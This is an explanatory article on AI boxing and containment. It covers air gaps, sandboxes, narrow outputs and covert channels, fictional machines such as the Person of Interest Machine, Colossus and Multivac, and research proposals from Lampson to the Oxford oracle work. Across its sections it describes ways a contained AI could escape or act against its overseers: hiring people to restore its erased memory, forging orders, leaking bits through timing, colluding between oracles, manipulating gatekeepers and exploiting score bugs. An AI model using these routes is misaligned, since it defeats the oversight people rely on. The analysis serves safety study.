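# Sealed AI: keeping a powerful predictive system off the network and limiting what it can say

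## What does it mean to seal an AI system off?

A sealed AI system runs on computers with no network connection and can give people only a very small output, such as a number, a yes or no, or a short answer. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed this design, under the names boxing, containment and confinement, as a way to get useful work from an AI system that might be dangerous if it could act freely. The simplest version is a machine in a locked room. Each morning a member of staff brings in a disk with the latest news, market prices, weather readings and shipping records. The machine then prints one number on a slip of paper, such as the percentage chance that a certain bank will fail within the month. Someone reads the slip and decides what to do. The predicting machine in the television series *Person of Interest* has a similarly small output, a person's social security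 number, but it is connected to live feeds from cameras, phones and e-mail.

### Four restrictions under one name

The entry on AI boxing at LessWrong, an online forum, describes a powerful AI cut off from the world apart from limited contact with a human go-between. This restricts both the AI's connections and its output. Many people also imagine that a boxed AI keeps no memory from one day to the next and pursues no goals of its own. Engineers can impose any one of these four conditions without the others, but they are easy to conflate because a boxed AI may meet all of them.

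A laptop on an aeroplane, running a chatbot that its owner downloaded beforehand, has no network connection, but it can still produce pages of text and save every conversation to disk. On a larger scale, Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without the live internet since October 2026, though the agents in training still work with browsers, computer-use tools and code. They do so in an offline training environment, a stored and simulated copy of the web that OpenAI calls an "offline world" in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026). An e-mail spam filter has the opposite combination. It runs in a connected data centre and handles mail from everywhere, but it gives only one of two verdicts on each message.

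Memory is separate from network access, since a chatbot can be online all day and still start every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) require a container to control both. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's.) Their container must block internet access and prevent the system from storing information that survives between tests or reading deleted files from a disk's free space. Developers must also be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state, so the system must never be able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software inside the hardware. These precautions matter because memory would let a system spread a plan over many sessions that each look harmless. In the locked room, even a thorough wipe might not be enough. If the newspapers report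 the number the machine gave on Monday, Tuesday's disk will contain a record of that answer and of what followed.

Containment limits what a system can reach and send, whatever its aims are. A weather model has no goals but is not contained, since it runs on connected computers, outputs whole maps and draws on years of records. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider the reverse case, a goal-seeking system that is deliberately contained. They assume a worst case in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, receives its highest possible reward for escaping, and can give at least one output that would lead to its release. The absence of goals is the hardest restriction to verify, because an inspector can trace a cable or count the permitted answers but has no comparably simple test for aims.

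### Ways of cutting the connection

The phrase "no network connection" covers arrangements that differ greatly in strength. The strictest is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from every outside network. Under a standard definition in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and data passes between them only when a person moves it. The disk that staff carry into the locked room meets both conditions. The definition does not mention radio, and in 2022 members of an industry group on web certificates discussed how to fix it. One of the drafts quoted in *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) added "or wirelessly".

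The term "air gap" is also used more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical" air gaps, in which software separates systems that share a network. *Logical perimeter*, an entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, uses "air gap" for the point where a person reviews what leaves the system. Neither arrangement would do much to reassure someone worried about a system that can find faults in software or mislead its reviewer.

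A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in a single direction, and its hardware is physically unable to send anything back, according to NIST's *unidirectional gateway*. With such a link, the locked room could receive a live feed instead of the daily disk. Many ordinary network programs wait for a reply to what they send, so software on the sending side has to supply the replies. The machine receives only what people outside choose to send. It cannot look up a web page, because that would require sending a request.

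A sandbox is a restricted software environment, usually on shared machines, that should keep a program from reaching anything outside it. NIST's *Sandbox* gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that once ran inside web pages and usually could not touch the user's files or the network. AI companies use much larger sandboxes. OpenAI describes its own as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a slide presentation. A virtual computer is software that behaves like a whole computer, and many can share one physical machine. The barrier in a sandbox is therefore software, and there may be a network connection just outside it.

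A rule against internet access is weaker still, because such rules tend to have exceptions. OpenAI switched off internet access for some tasks, but at one time it let models in those sandboxes reach Artifactory, another company's package manager, to install the software they needed. After an incident in July 2026, it reduced the number of connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic has also taken its internal agent evaluations off the live internet, though this does not by itself imply an air gap.

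### Oracles, predictors and agents

An oracle is an AI system that may only answer questions. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, users give it a list of companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the coming week, and it names one. A predictor estimates what will happen or what is likely, like a weather model that gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. An agent pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's Dots are agents that browse the web and use apps on a person's behalf.

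These categories overlap because "oracle" describes what a system may send out, "predictor" describes its task, and "agent" describes how it works. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle as a system that makes predictions to answer questions about the future, which makes every oracle a predictor. In the broader sense, an oracle could also check a mathematical proof, which doesn't involve predicting the future. More importantly for safety, restricting a system to answering questions limits only its output. The system could still plan, and could choose its answers for their effect on readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat their oracle as an agent for this reason.

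A system with no plans can also change the world through its predictions. Suppose the slip of paper gives the bank a 90 per cent chance of failing and the figure gets out. Depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true because people read it and act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is an attempt to prevent this. It earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads before an automatic system has scored them.

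### How much a narrow channel can carry

An output channel is any route by which a system's results reach people or machines outside, and engineers measure the information it carries in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Each additional answer doubles the number of possibilities that can be distinguished, so two answers can distinguish four possibilities, ten can distinguish 1,024, and the twenty in a game of twenty questions can distinguish 1,048,576.

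Bandwidth is the amount a channel can carry, in bits per answer or per second. The bank forecast, a whole number from 0 to 100, carries a little under seven bits. A 300-word chatbot reply takes up around 14,000 bits when stored at eight bits per character. A system limited to the forecast has far fewer messages to choose from, and so far less room for an argument, a threat or hidden instructions. The strictest level in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), "heavy containment", aims to prevent the system from sending messages complex enough for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or help. The most likely target is the gatekeeper, the person who reads the output and could release the system.

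The limit on output protects the gatekeeper only if the designers count all the information that gets out. A year of daily percentages adds up to about 2,400 bits, enough to spell out some 300 characters. The time of printing also carries information. If the machine can choose the minute at which the slip appears, it has 1,440 choices a day, which can convey more than ten bits, more than the number on the slip can. A covert channel is a route like this one, which the designers did not intend to carry information.

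Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a case in which short messages are combined into a longer one. Suppose the users are confident that any five-bit message is safe. Five bits can distinguish only 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they need ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the remaining five. This works if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they cannot judge either half until they have both, the oracles may collude to produce a dangerous ten-bit message from two halves that are harmless alone.

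Babcock and colleagues accept that limiting a system to answering a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from persuading people to let it out, but they expect the limit to make the system far less useful and much harder to develop and study. A bare number also comes without reasons, so someone who reads "83" on the slip cannot tell whether the machine has found something in the shipping records or has misread them.

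### Three purposes of isolation

One purpose of sealing an AI system off is to stop it from acting on the world. AI companies more often isolate their computers to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes how the company protects its weights inside a secured research environment. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* reports further measures, including offline servers, fingerprint scans and a ban on internet use without approval. A third purpose is to stop secret data from leaking. An intelligence agency or a hospital may run an AI system on a closed network so that the records the system has read stay inside.

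Protection against one of these dangers may do little about another. OpenAI tightened its rules after the Chinese company DeepSeek allegedly used distillation, the training of a new model on the answers of an existing one. Distillation works through the model's ordinary output, so a fingerprint scanner at the server room doesn't prevent it. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still let the model talk to millions of people and operate their apps. A closed military network may keep its secrets from outsiders but still connect thousands of computers, and an AI system inside would be within reach of all of them.

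Tight containment can still fail to prevent theft or leaks. A machine that may only answer yes or no can leak a 256-bit encryption key in 256 answers if someone who knows the code is listening. A burglar who gets into the room can steal the disks, however little the system is allowed to print. The protection a one-way link gives depends on its direction. Factory operators may want one that points outward, so that engineers can watch the readings but nobody can send the machinery commands. The same link on an AI system would keep intruders out but let the system send whatever it produced. Human review also carries a different risk with an AI. A censor who checks outgoing documents for secrets knows roughly what to look for, but someone who reviews a persuasive AI's output may be the person it is meant to influence.

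LessWrong's entry describes two challenges in containment, keeping the system from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing someone to let it out. Both raise the practical question of whether the seal holds against technical faults and the weaknesses of the people in charge. Even if it holds, somebody will read the number the system outputs and act on it, so a second question is whether that output is both safe and useful.

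## How do stories build sealed predicting machines, and how do they fail?

The CBS crime drama *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) follows people who receive a number from a secret machine and have to decide what to do about it. Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, and his business partner, Nathan Ingram, build the surveillance computer for the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Machine, as they call it, monitors e-mail, phone calls, street cameras and payments to predict who will soon be involved in planned violence.

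### What Finch restricts, and why

The Machine sorts what it finds into two lists. Events that would kill many people are "relevant", and it reports them to the National Security Agency or the FBI. Ordinary murders and kidnappings are "irrelevant", and it erases that list every night at midnight. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, a reference page by fans of the series, the Machine reports a relevant case by inserting someone's social security number, the nine-digit number that identifies a person in US government records, into an agency's files with no explanation or sign of its origin. Irrelevant numbers reach Finch through a back door in the software. The Machine calls a payphone and gives him coded book titles and authors' initials. The books' library classification numbers combine to form the social security number.

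The series and its creator, Jonathan Nolan, suggest several reasons for releasing only a number, and none of them concerns what the Machine itself might do. In the first episode, transcribed in Person of Interest Wiki's *Pilot*, Finch tells John Reese, a former CIA agent he wants to hire, that he would lose his back door if anyone found out about it, so he takes only nine digits. According to IMDb's synopsis, Finch withholds the details of each case from the government so that officials cannot abuse the system. Nolan's comments point to privacy. Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity* reports him saying that Finch's answer to the problems of mass surveillance was to build an AI that could detect criminal intent "and then lock it completely away". He compared it to the software that scanned Gmail messages to choose advertisements.

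Finch also refuses to allow remote access, since a hacker could use it to take control. Anyone who wants to alter the Machine has to reach its hardware, which the government keeps at the Hanford nuclear site.

Of the limits on the Machine, only the one on its memory guards against the Machine itself. It deletes its memory every midnight and rebuilds itself 1.618 seconds later from its core code and the relevant numbers. Finch had built 42 other versions during development, and they had tried to escape, to kill him or to kill each other. He tells Ingram that letting the Machine evolve beyond its programming is an "existential risk humanity cannot afford". Ingram thinks the deletion is cruel, because memories make us who we are.

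The Machine has a narrow official output and a short memory, but no air gap. It receives feeds, and it can write to government files and make phone calls so that it can deliver its numbers. Finch's rule against remote access keeps intruders out, but it doesn't stop the Machine from reaching outside systems.

### What a bare number leaves out

Reese's first case concerns Diane Hansen, a prosecutor in New York. Finch does not know whether she will be the attacker or the victim, or whether the attack is five minutes or a week away. To find out, Reese breaks into her flat, copies files from her laptop, watches her through a hidden camera and turns her phone into a listening device. He decides that a group of corrupt police officers means to kill her and follows her to a back street to protect her, where he discovers that she is the group's leader. The officers capture him, but he escapes just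 in time to save their real target, a colleague of Hansen's whom Reese had suspected of working with the killers.

The Machine could have prevented this mistake. A later episode shows it scoring a man on factors such as motivation and capability to determine whether he is a victim or a perpetrator. It could report that verdict with one extra bit. The restriction also does little to protect Hansen's privacy, since Finch and Reese respond by collecting private details themselves.

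Government readers misunderstand the numbers too. In the episode "4C", the Machine reports an airline passenger named Owen Matthews because an assassin plans to crash the plane. The intelligence unit that handles the number takes it as a warning that Matthews will embarrass the country if he testifies. The Machine then goes beyond its official channel and gets Reese onto the plane.

People who ask where the numbers come from put themselves in danger. Sameen Shaw, a government assassin, kills people on information from a source she knows only as "Research". The critic Abigail Nussbaum recounts in PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* that Shaw's employers mark her for death after her partner starts to investigate that source. The nightly erasure also does harm. Ingram, who could not accept abandoning the people on the irrelevant list, dies in a bombing. When Finch looks at the list the following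 night, he finds that the Machine had classed his friend as irrelevant.

### How the limits give way

The failure of the memory limit comes to light in "Zero Day", near the end of the second season. The Machine gives Finch the number of Ernest Thornhill, the head of a data-entry company, who has been buying up payphone businesses. The Machine invented Thornhill and runs the company in his name. It prints out its memories in encrypted form, and after the deletion Thornhill's employees type them back in. A recap of *Person of Interest* on the discussion site MetaFilter describes Finch finding only gibberish on the sheets, so the typists cannot know what they are restoring.

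Finch's code works as intended, but it can only delete what the Machine stores inside itself. Finch overlooked that a system with money and a telephone could hire people to keep its memory for it. Thornhill's office does this deliberately for the whole memory, while the newspapers on the locked room's daily disk might preserve part of a system's memory by accident.

Finch's ban on remote access fails because of an emergency procedure he created himself. He programmed the Machine to recover from a complete restart by calling a particular payphone and giving whoever answered full access for 24 hours. To force a restart, Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company that wants control of the Machine, has a virus planted on the Defense Department's internal network. The virus floods the Machine with false data, so numbers arrive too late and people die. Root, a hacker who wants to set the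 Machine free, answers the call, and Finch splices the line so that Reese can answer as well.

When Root and Finch reach Hanford, the Machine is gone. Finch had also hidden code in it that would free it to protect itself if it was threatened, and the virus triggered that code. The Machine had moved out node by node over five weeks, after impersonating a senior official known as the Special Counsel to confirm the order. It settles in the national electricity grid, where workers at another of its companies install its boxes on the power lines. The workers are forbidden to look inside, and one who does disappears.

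Hanford's walls did not help here, because the people in charge of the hardware believed their order was genuine. Guards who accept instructions by phone or e-mail cannot contain a system that can forge those instructions.

### Samaritan, the open rival

Samaritan is a second AI, built by a former colleague of Finch's and later acquired by Decima. The series calls it an open system, meaning that its operators can see everything it collects and every conclusion it reaches, and can point it at anyone they choose. The term has nothing to do with the internet. Samaritan's operators would not have needed to break into Hansen's flat to learn which side she was on.

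Samaritan soon does far more than stop attacks. Nussbaum's examples include putting spyware on schoolchildren's computers, buying and selling newspapers to get rid of troublesome journalists, and taking over a small town's government to hide a factory making brain implants. Decima's chief, John Greer, wants Samaritan to impose order on the world because he thinks people have governed it badly. He is eager to give Samaritan this influence, so it doesn't have to trick or overpower him.

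After Samaritan nearly destroys the Machine, Finch opens it up, rebuilding it so that his team can ask it questions and it can keep its memories. At first the rebuilt Machine cannot tell past from present. It relives Reese's work for the CIA and Finch's attempts to destroy it during development, concludes that both men are threats, and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch corrects it by showing it pictures of the people the team has saved. The memories he once feared lead it to attack his friends, but it also needs memories to recognize its mistake.

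The series also shows stricter isolation when Finch runs small copies of the Machine and Samaritan against each other on a laptop inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The Machine's copy loses more than ten billion contests. The Machine suggests that it lost because it knew the contests were simulations, and it defeats Samaritan in the final episode. If that explanation is right, the cage contained the copies but made the test misleading.

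The other example is a backup that Samaritan keeps on an air-gapped server in a Federal Reserve building. An air gap protects whatever is behind it, in this case a dangerous AI, so the backup survives when Finch releases a virus that destroys the original. Finch then breaks in to infect the backup too, and a compressed version escapes to a satellite.

### A computer that works through its answers

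In Isaac Asimov's short story "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), the failure comes from the machine's answers. A giant computer called Multivac holds detailed records on every adult and gives officials a daily list of probable crimes, which they prevent. One day the list includes a crime so serious that the officials who see it hide its nature even from their superior. They put the man named on the list, Joseph Manners, under house arrest, and the probability of the crime goes up.

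The danger comes from Manners's sixteen-year-old son, Ben, because Multivac files children under their parents. Ben asks the computer how he can help his father, and its instructions lead him to a control that would wreck the machine. The officials work out what is happening and stop him in time. One of them then asks Multivac what it wants most, and it answers that it wants to die.

Members of the public can put questions to Multivac, so it is not boxed, but it influences events using only its permitted output. It gives the officials a forecast and answers a question from Ben, a worried boy. An inspector who read only the forecast would find nothing wrong with it, because it is accurate and the arrest is the natural response, but the arrest also sends Ben to the computer.

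A machine restricted to names and percentages could have provoked the arrest, but it could not have given Ben directions. Asimov's plot supports limiting the output up to a point, but it also shows that even a short forecast can change what people do. Multivac has a motive, while Abram Demski's later story is about whether a program called Predict-O-Matic could steer people without one.

### Operators who grant the connection

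*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, and its 1970 film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, are about a defence computer rather than a forecaster. In the film, the United States gives Colossus control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it. Almost at once it detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a communication link. The leaders of both countries agree. The machines begin with simple arithmetic, move on to mathematics new to their makers, and then converse in a language nobody else can follow.

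The alarmed governments cut the link. When they refuse to restore it, each machine fires a missile, and the governments give in too late to save one of the targets. The two systems then join and take control of the world. The operators provide the connection themselves, first out of curiosity and then out of fear, so nobody has to break through the mountain or find a hidden route out of it. Colossus can threaten them only because they had already given it missiles, whereas the person playing the AI in the AI-box role-plays has only words.

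The mountain was built to keep people away from the computer, so it also stops Colossus's makers from getting in to switch it off when it turns on them. Finch's rule that only someone standing beside the hardware can alter the Machine carries the same risk.

In Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, Nolan named *Colossus* as an important inspiration. He was interested in the arms race. He pointed out that the Americans were not the only people to develop an atomic bomb, and he and his fellow producer Greg Plageman could not resist adding a second Machine. In their story, as in *Colossus*, careful limits on one system do not stop someone else from building another.

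### Nolan on the Machine and on AI

Nolan had the idea for the series while writing the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, in which the hero hunts the Joker with a vast surveillance system based on mobile phones. He realised that processing so much data would require neural networks, according to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025). He consulted Elon Musk and two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, on technical details.

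He has for years taken seriously the possibility that such systems could really exist. In 2014 he told BuzzFeed he was "pretty confident" that artificial general intelligence would emerge within ten years. After the third season ended, he predicted in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest‘s Creators Had To Fight For The Show To Include A.I.* that there would be a messy period of competing artificial intelligences rather than a single dominant one. In 2025 he told Semafor that people were living through the emergence of another sentient species. He claimed no special foresight, saying the pieces had been there for anyone who cared to look.

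He worries about more ordinary dangers than those in his plots. In a 2024 interview for the Sundance Festival, which Semafor quotes, he said he was afraid of people misusing AI or being misled by it, not of robots. Sealing a system would not remove those dangers.

### Stories as evidence

Stories like these are useful for exposing gaps in a plan. An office full of typists who re-enter a system's memory each day shows why deleting that memory every night may not be enough. Engineers can then ask whether a real system would have what the plot requires, such as a printer, a bank account and staff who follow orders without checking them. Designers can remove each of these, and it is worth looking for them even if nobody thinks the plot is likely.

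Stories can't establish how likely the failure is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He had noticed that people often brought up *The Matrix* or the *Terminator* films when discussing AI. They did not believe the films were true, and some defended them as a harmless starting point. Yudkowsky replied that a vivid example shapes later thinking even when everyone knows it is invented, because people judge an outcome more likely when they can easily picture it.

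He added that even a careful novelist has to choose one course of events, while a forecaster assigns probabilities to many. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. Nobody would want to read a whole novel like that, so novels leave out the probabilities that a forecast is meant to provide.

The production history of *Person of Interest* shows how little its events depend on what AI systems would do. In TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses Reflect on the Drama’s Journey*, Plageman recalls that Samaritan stayed in the story a season longer than the network wanted. CBS later ordered only thirteen episodes for the last season, which forced the writers to compress the ending. The Machine's escape turns out well because Nolan had seen few benevolent AIs in books and wanted to write about one. If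 the seal had held, the later seasons would have had much less to show.

The same caution applies to the benefits. Finch tells Reese that his information is incomplete but "never wrong", and the writers can guarantee this because they also decide who commits the crimes. Nussbaum objects that the series never questions whether terrorism is the constant threat that would justify the Machine. Nolan compared the Machine with the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, and told Gizmodo that the science-fictional part was that "our Machine works".

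## What have researchers proposed for containing a powerful AI?

Thornhill's typists get around the Machine's memory limit with ordinary office work, and real programs can leak information by similarly mundane means. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, catalogued several of them in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which examines how to run a program so that it cannot pass on what it learns. Later proposals for containing an AI face many of the same difficulties.

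### Lampson's untrusted program

Lampson was thinking of commercial software. A customer gives private figures to a program somebody else wrote, such as one that calculates taxes, and the program's owner would like to see those figures. If the program calculates badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but the customer will probably never know if it leaks the figures.

The program could write the data to a file that its owner can open. It could also hide the data in the customer's bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. For example, a charge of $10.47 instead of $10.46 could signal something to an owner who knows the code, without the customer noticing. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.

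A program can even send data by opening files that it only reads. Some operating systems block writing to a file while another program has it open for reading. The confined program can therefore hold a file open to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, and the owner's program reads the signal by trying to open the same file for writing. The two programs use two more files to signal when each is ready for the next bit. The confined program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine while the owner's program watches for slowdowns. Other users' activity makes that signal noisy, but a suitable code can still carry a message reliably, however small the slowdowns.

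Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. He then considered total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program. This would work, but he judged it impractical because even reading a disk involves the supervisor, the part of the operating system that serves every program on the machine. His workable version lets a confined program call others that are either confined or trustworthy. The supervisor has to be trustworthy, so its programmers must list and block every channel through it. Lampson conceded that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a moderately complex system.

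For channels that nobody can remove, Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into them. For example, the customer works out the bill in advance from published prices. The supervisor slows the program down or adds pointless disk activity until its visible behaviour matches what the customer specified. Because this can be inefficient, Lampson also suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much can leak and accepting leaks up to that limit.

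All this assumes that an accomplice outside is listening, that the hardware and supervisor behave as their makers intended, and that the customer is safe. Lampson put no limit on what the program may tell the person who runs it, since the secrets are that person's own, but with a dangerous AI, the person reading the answers is the one who needs protecting.

### Vinge's fast prisoner

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could confine a superhuman machine with rules or physical barriers, then examine its results and use them safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium, that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

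Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could come up with helpful advice that would "incidentally" bring about their release. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters. In that time the masters might read only one message, which the prisoner would have had years to write.

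The argument depends on the masters wanting advice and on a link that can carry enough information to convey it. A prisoner who may send only a whole number from 0 to 100 cannot explain how to build anything, even after centuries of thought. The argument also depends on how much speed can achieve. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. He used the example of a fast prisoner because it is easy to picture, but thought that a mind deeper than ours would be a more profound change than one that was only faster.

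He objected separately to building rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. The same commercial pressure applies to a narrow output channel, even if it contains the AI perfectly.

### Chalmers's simulated world

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, considered raising an AI that, unlike Vinge's prisoner, would not know that it had masters to persuade. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence that he discussed: direct programming, copying the brain, learning and simulated evolution. He thought evolution was the most likely to work and the safest. It would take place in a simulated world that people create and monitor, and that runs faster than nature. The systems would grow up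 inside the simulation with "no red pills", a reference to the pill in *The Matrix* that shows the hero that his world is an illusion.

Such a seal has to block information in both directions. The systems can learn from facts about human beings that they have an audience and how to influence it, and any discoveries that get out expose people to whatever the systems have produced. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, concluded that a complete seal is either impossible or pointless, because people can benefit from the simulated world only by communicating with it or at least watching it, and both let information out. He also thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would.

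How well an AI can be kept from learning about the outside world depends on how much it can infer from a few clues, and researchers disagree about that. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* contrasts two opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much about how the world works from a very small amount of data. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that gaining knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. Existing theory could not settle the disagreement.

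Ignorance of the outside world also rules out many useful tasks. The machine in the locked room needs news about banks to estimate whether one will fail, so the daily disk breaks Chalmers's seal even if the machine never prints anything. A simulated world suits problems that don't require such news, such as a proof in pure mathematics. A system also could not learn what people value without information about people, which it would also need to manipulate them.

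### The Oxford oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, accepted that a contained AI has to produce some output and studied how to control an oracle. A shorter companion manuscript from their group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, goes through the precautions one by one.

The proposed physical barriers are deliberately crude. The computer would sit in a Faraday cage that holds inert gas or a vacuum, and would have no manipulators and little or no control over anything with moving parts. The cage could stand in a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper is willing to set off. Crude barriers have an advantage over sophisticated ones because an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock by blinking a light at it, but it could not break down a wall without limbs.

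The next precaution is to restrict answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each of which carries at most 1.6 bits. The AI would then need far longer to talk the reader into something. A probability given to three figures, such as 0.732, can carry about ten bits, more than six of the three-way answers combined, though the manuscript notes that users may then need fewer follow-up questions. The content of even narrow answers can still influence people, for example by approving one line of research and rejecting another.

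Operators could also reset the oracle after each run. Limiting what it receives is likely to be less useful, because every question contains some information about the people asking. Nobody can calculate how much a superintelligence could deduce from a question, so users might reveal more about themselves than they intend and never find out.

The manuscript's proposed method for catching an oracle that lies is to ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then check a random sample of the answers. The users must choose the sample after they have the answers, because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might answer those honestly and lie on the rest. If they check a thousand answers and find no errors, the usual statistical rule lets them be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than three answers in every thousand are wrong. A batch of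 100,000 could still contain nearly 300 false answers, and a single one might be enough for an oracle to carry out a plan. The method also limits the oracle to saving people time, because they cannot ask it anything they couldn't eventually work out themselves.

Another check is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie succeeds only if they all choose the same one, so an oracle that cannot predict the others may do best to tell the truth. The oracles should be quite different, preferably with different aims that are hidden from one another. Copies of one model would be a poor choice, since they are likely to arrive at the same lie without communicating. The manuscript describes bait, such as extra computing power left where the oracle is forbidden to take it, as less reliable. Bait can expose a system during early development, but a superintelligent one would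 recognise an obvious trap.

"Thinking Inside the Box: Controlling and Using an Oracle AI" predicted that the largest gains would come from shaping the oracle's goals. Written rules are difficult because even apparently simple terms are hard to define. An instruction to stay in the box has to define the box and the oracle, including any copies or near-copies of its code, and has to allow waste heat to escape but not a laser beam. Training by reward avoids some of these definitions, but it also teaches the system which answers please people, which gives it practice in manipulating them. Another option is to make the oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people, an idea related to the counterfactual oracle.

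Despite these difficulties, the manuscript argues that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe AI that acts freely. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a free-acting AI to follow their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This makes the oracle easier to specify, but doesn't settle who gets to ask the questions. The manuscript accepts that owners might use the answers selfishly or destructively. It calls its survey of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise" and denies that a box alone would make a superintelligence safe. An oracle might design a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off.

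### Graded answers and an encrypted machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, combined Lampson's question with Chalmers's in 2012 by treating AI as a confinement problem. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, which he co-wrote, he classified levels of communication by how much information passes between the system and people. Operators can use such a scale to choose how much risk to take. They might allow a weak system to converse freely, limit a more capable one to multiple-choice answers, and, at the strictest level, allow no communication at all. He also proposed a class of safe questions to ask such a system and a protocol against steganography, which is hiding messages inside innocent-looking output.

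One of the stricter proposals has the system answer a small number of yes-or-no questions, and a secure procedure shuffles the answers before anyone sees them. If the order were fixed, the system could use twenty answers to send any twenty-bit message. Shuffling takes away its control over the order. This protects an unsuspecting reader better than it guards against an accomplice who can match each answer to its question and restore the original order.

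*Guidelines* says methods of this kind prevent even a superintelligent AI from tricking an operator into something dangerous. The Oxford manuscript is more doubtful about short answers, and the disagreement is partly about what counts as a trick. Twenty bits are too few for a threat or a persuasive speech, but a false "yes" when asked whether a reactor design is safe could still lead operators to build a dangerous reactor. Short answers are therefore safest when the operators also choose questions on which a wrong answer would do little harm.

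In a 2010 LessWrong post called "Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed running an entire AI under homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. A computer can, for example, add two encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted total that it cannot read. The computer running the AI would likewise hold only encrypted values, and the AI's output would stay unreadable until someone with the secret key decrypted it.

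This encryption blocks several of Lampson's leaks. An observer who copies the machine's memory cannot read it without the key. The computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the hidden values are, so the AI cannot send signals by varying the computer's workload. The key has to stay on a different machine, and the person who holds it controls how much of the answer to decrypt. The box relies on the encryption being unbreakable, even by the AI inside, and on the key holder resisting any temptation to decrypt more. A decrypted answer is as dangerous as any other answer of the same length.

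Calculating on encrypted data takes vastly more computing power than calculating on ordinary data. *Guidelines* classes both the encrypted box and the shuffled answers as heavy containment, along with putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach.

### A container for testing

Babcock and colleagues thought such measures were too burdensome for any competitive project, and looked for less demanding ones that developers might adopt. They also had a more modest aim, which was to test an unfamiliar AI in a container so that its makers could find and fix its faults. *Guidelines*, which the same three researchers wrote the following year, states that containment is not a long-term solution to AI safety.

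Researchers have illustrated the danger with an AI that has no hostile intent and whose only goal is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. An AI could use such a bug to set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the game can store. But the software that reports scores to the AI may be able to handle larger numbers. If so, the AI has a reason to look for bugs in the program that runs the game, and exploiting one would let it run code on a real server. Developers would need to test whether their system behaves this way, but the tests might give it the opportunity to do so.

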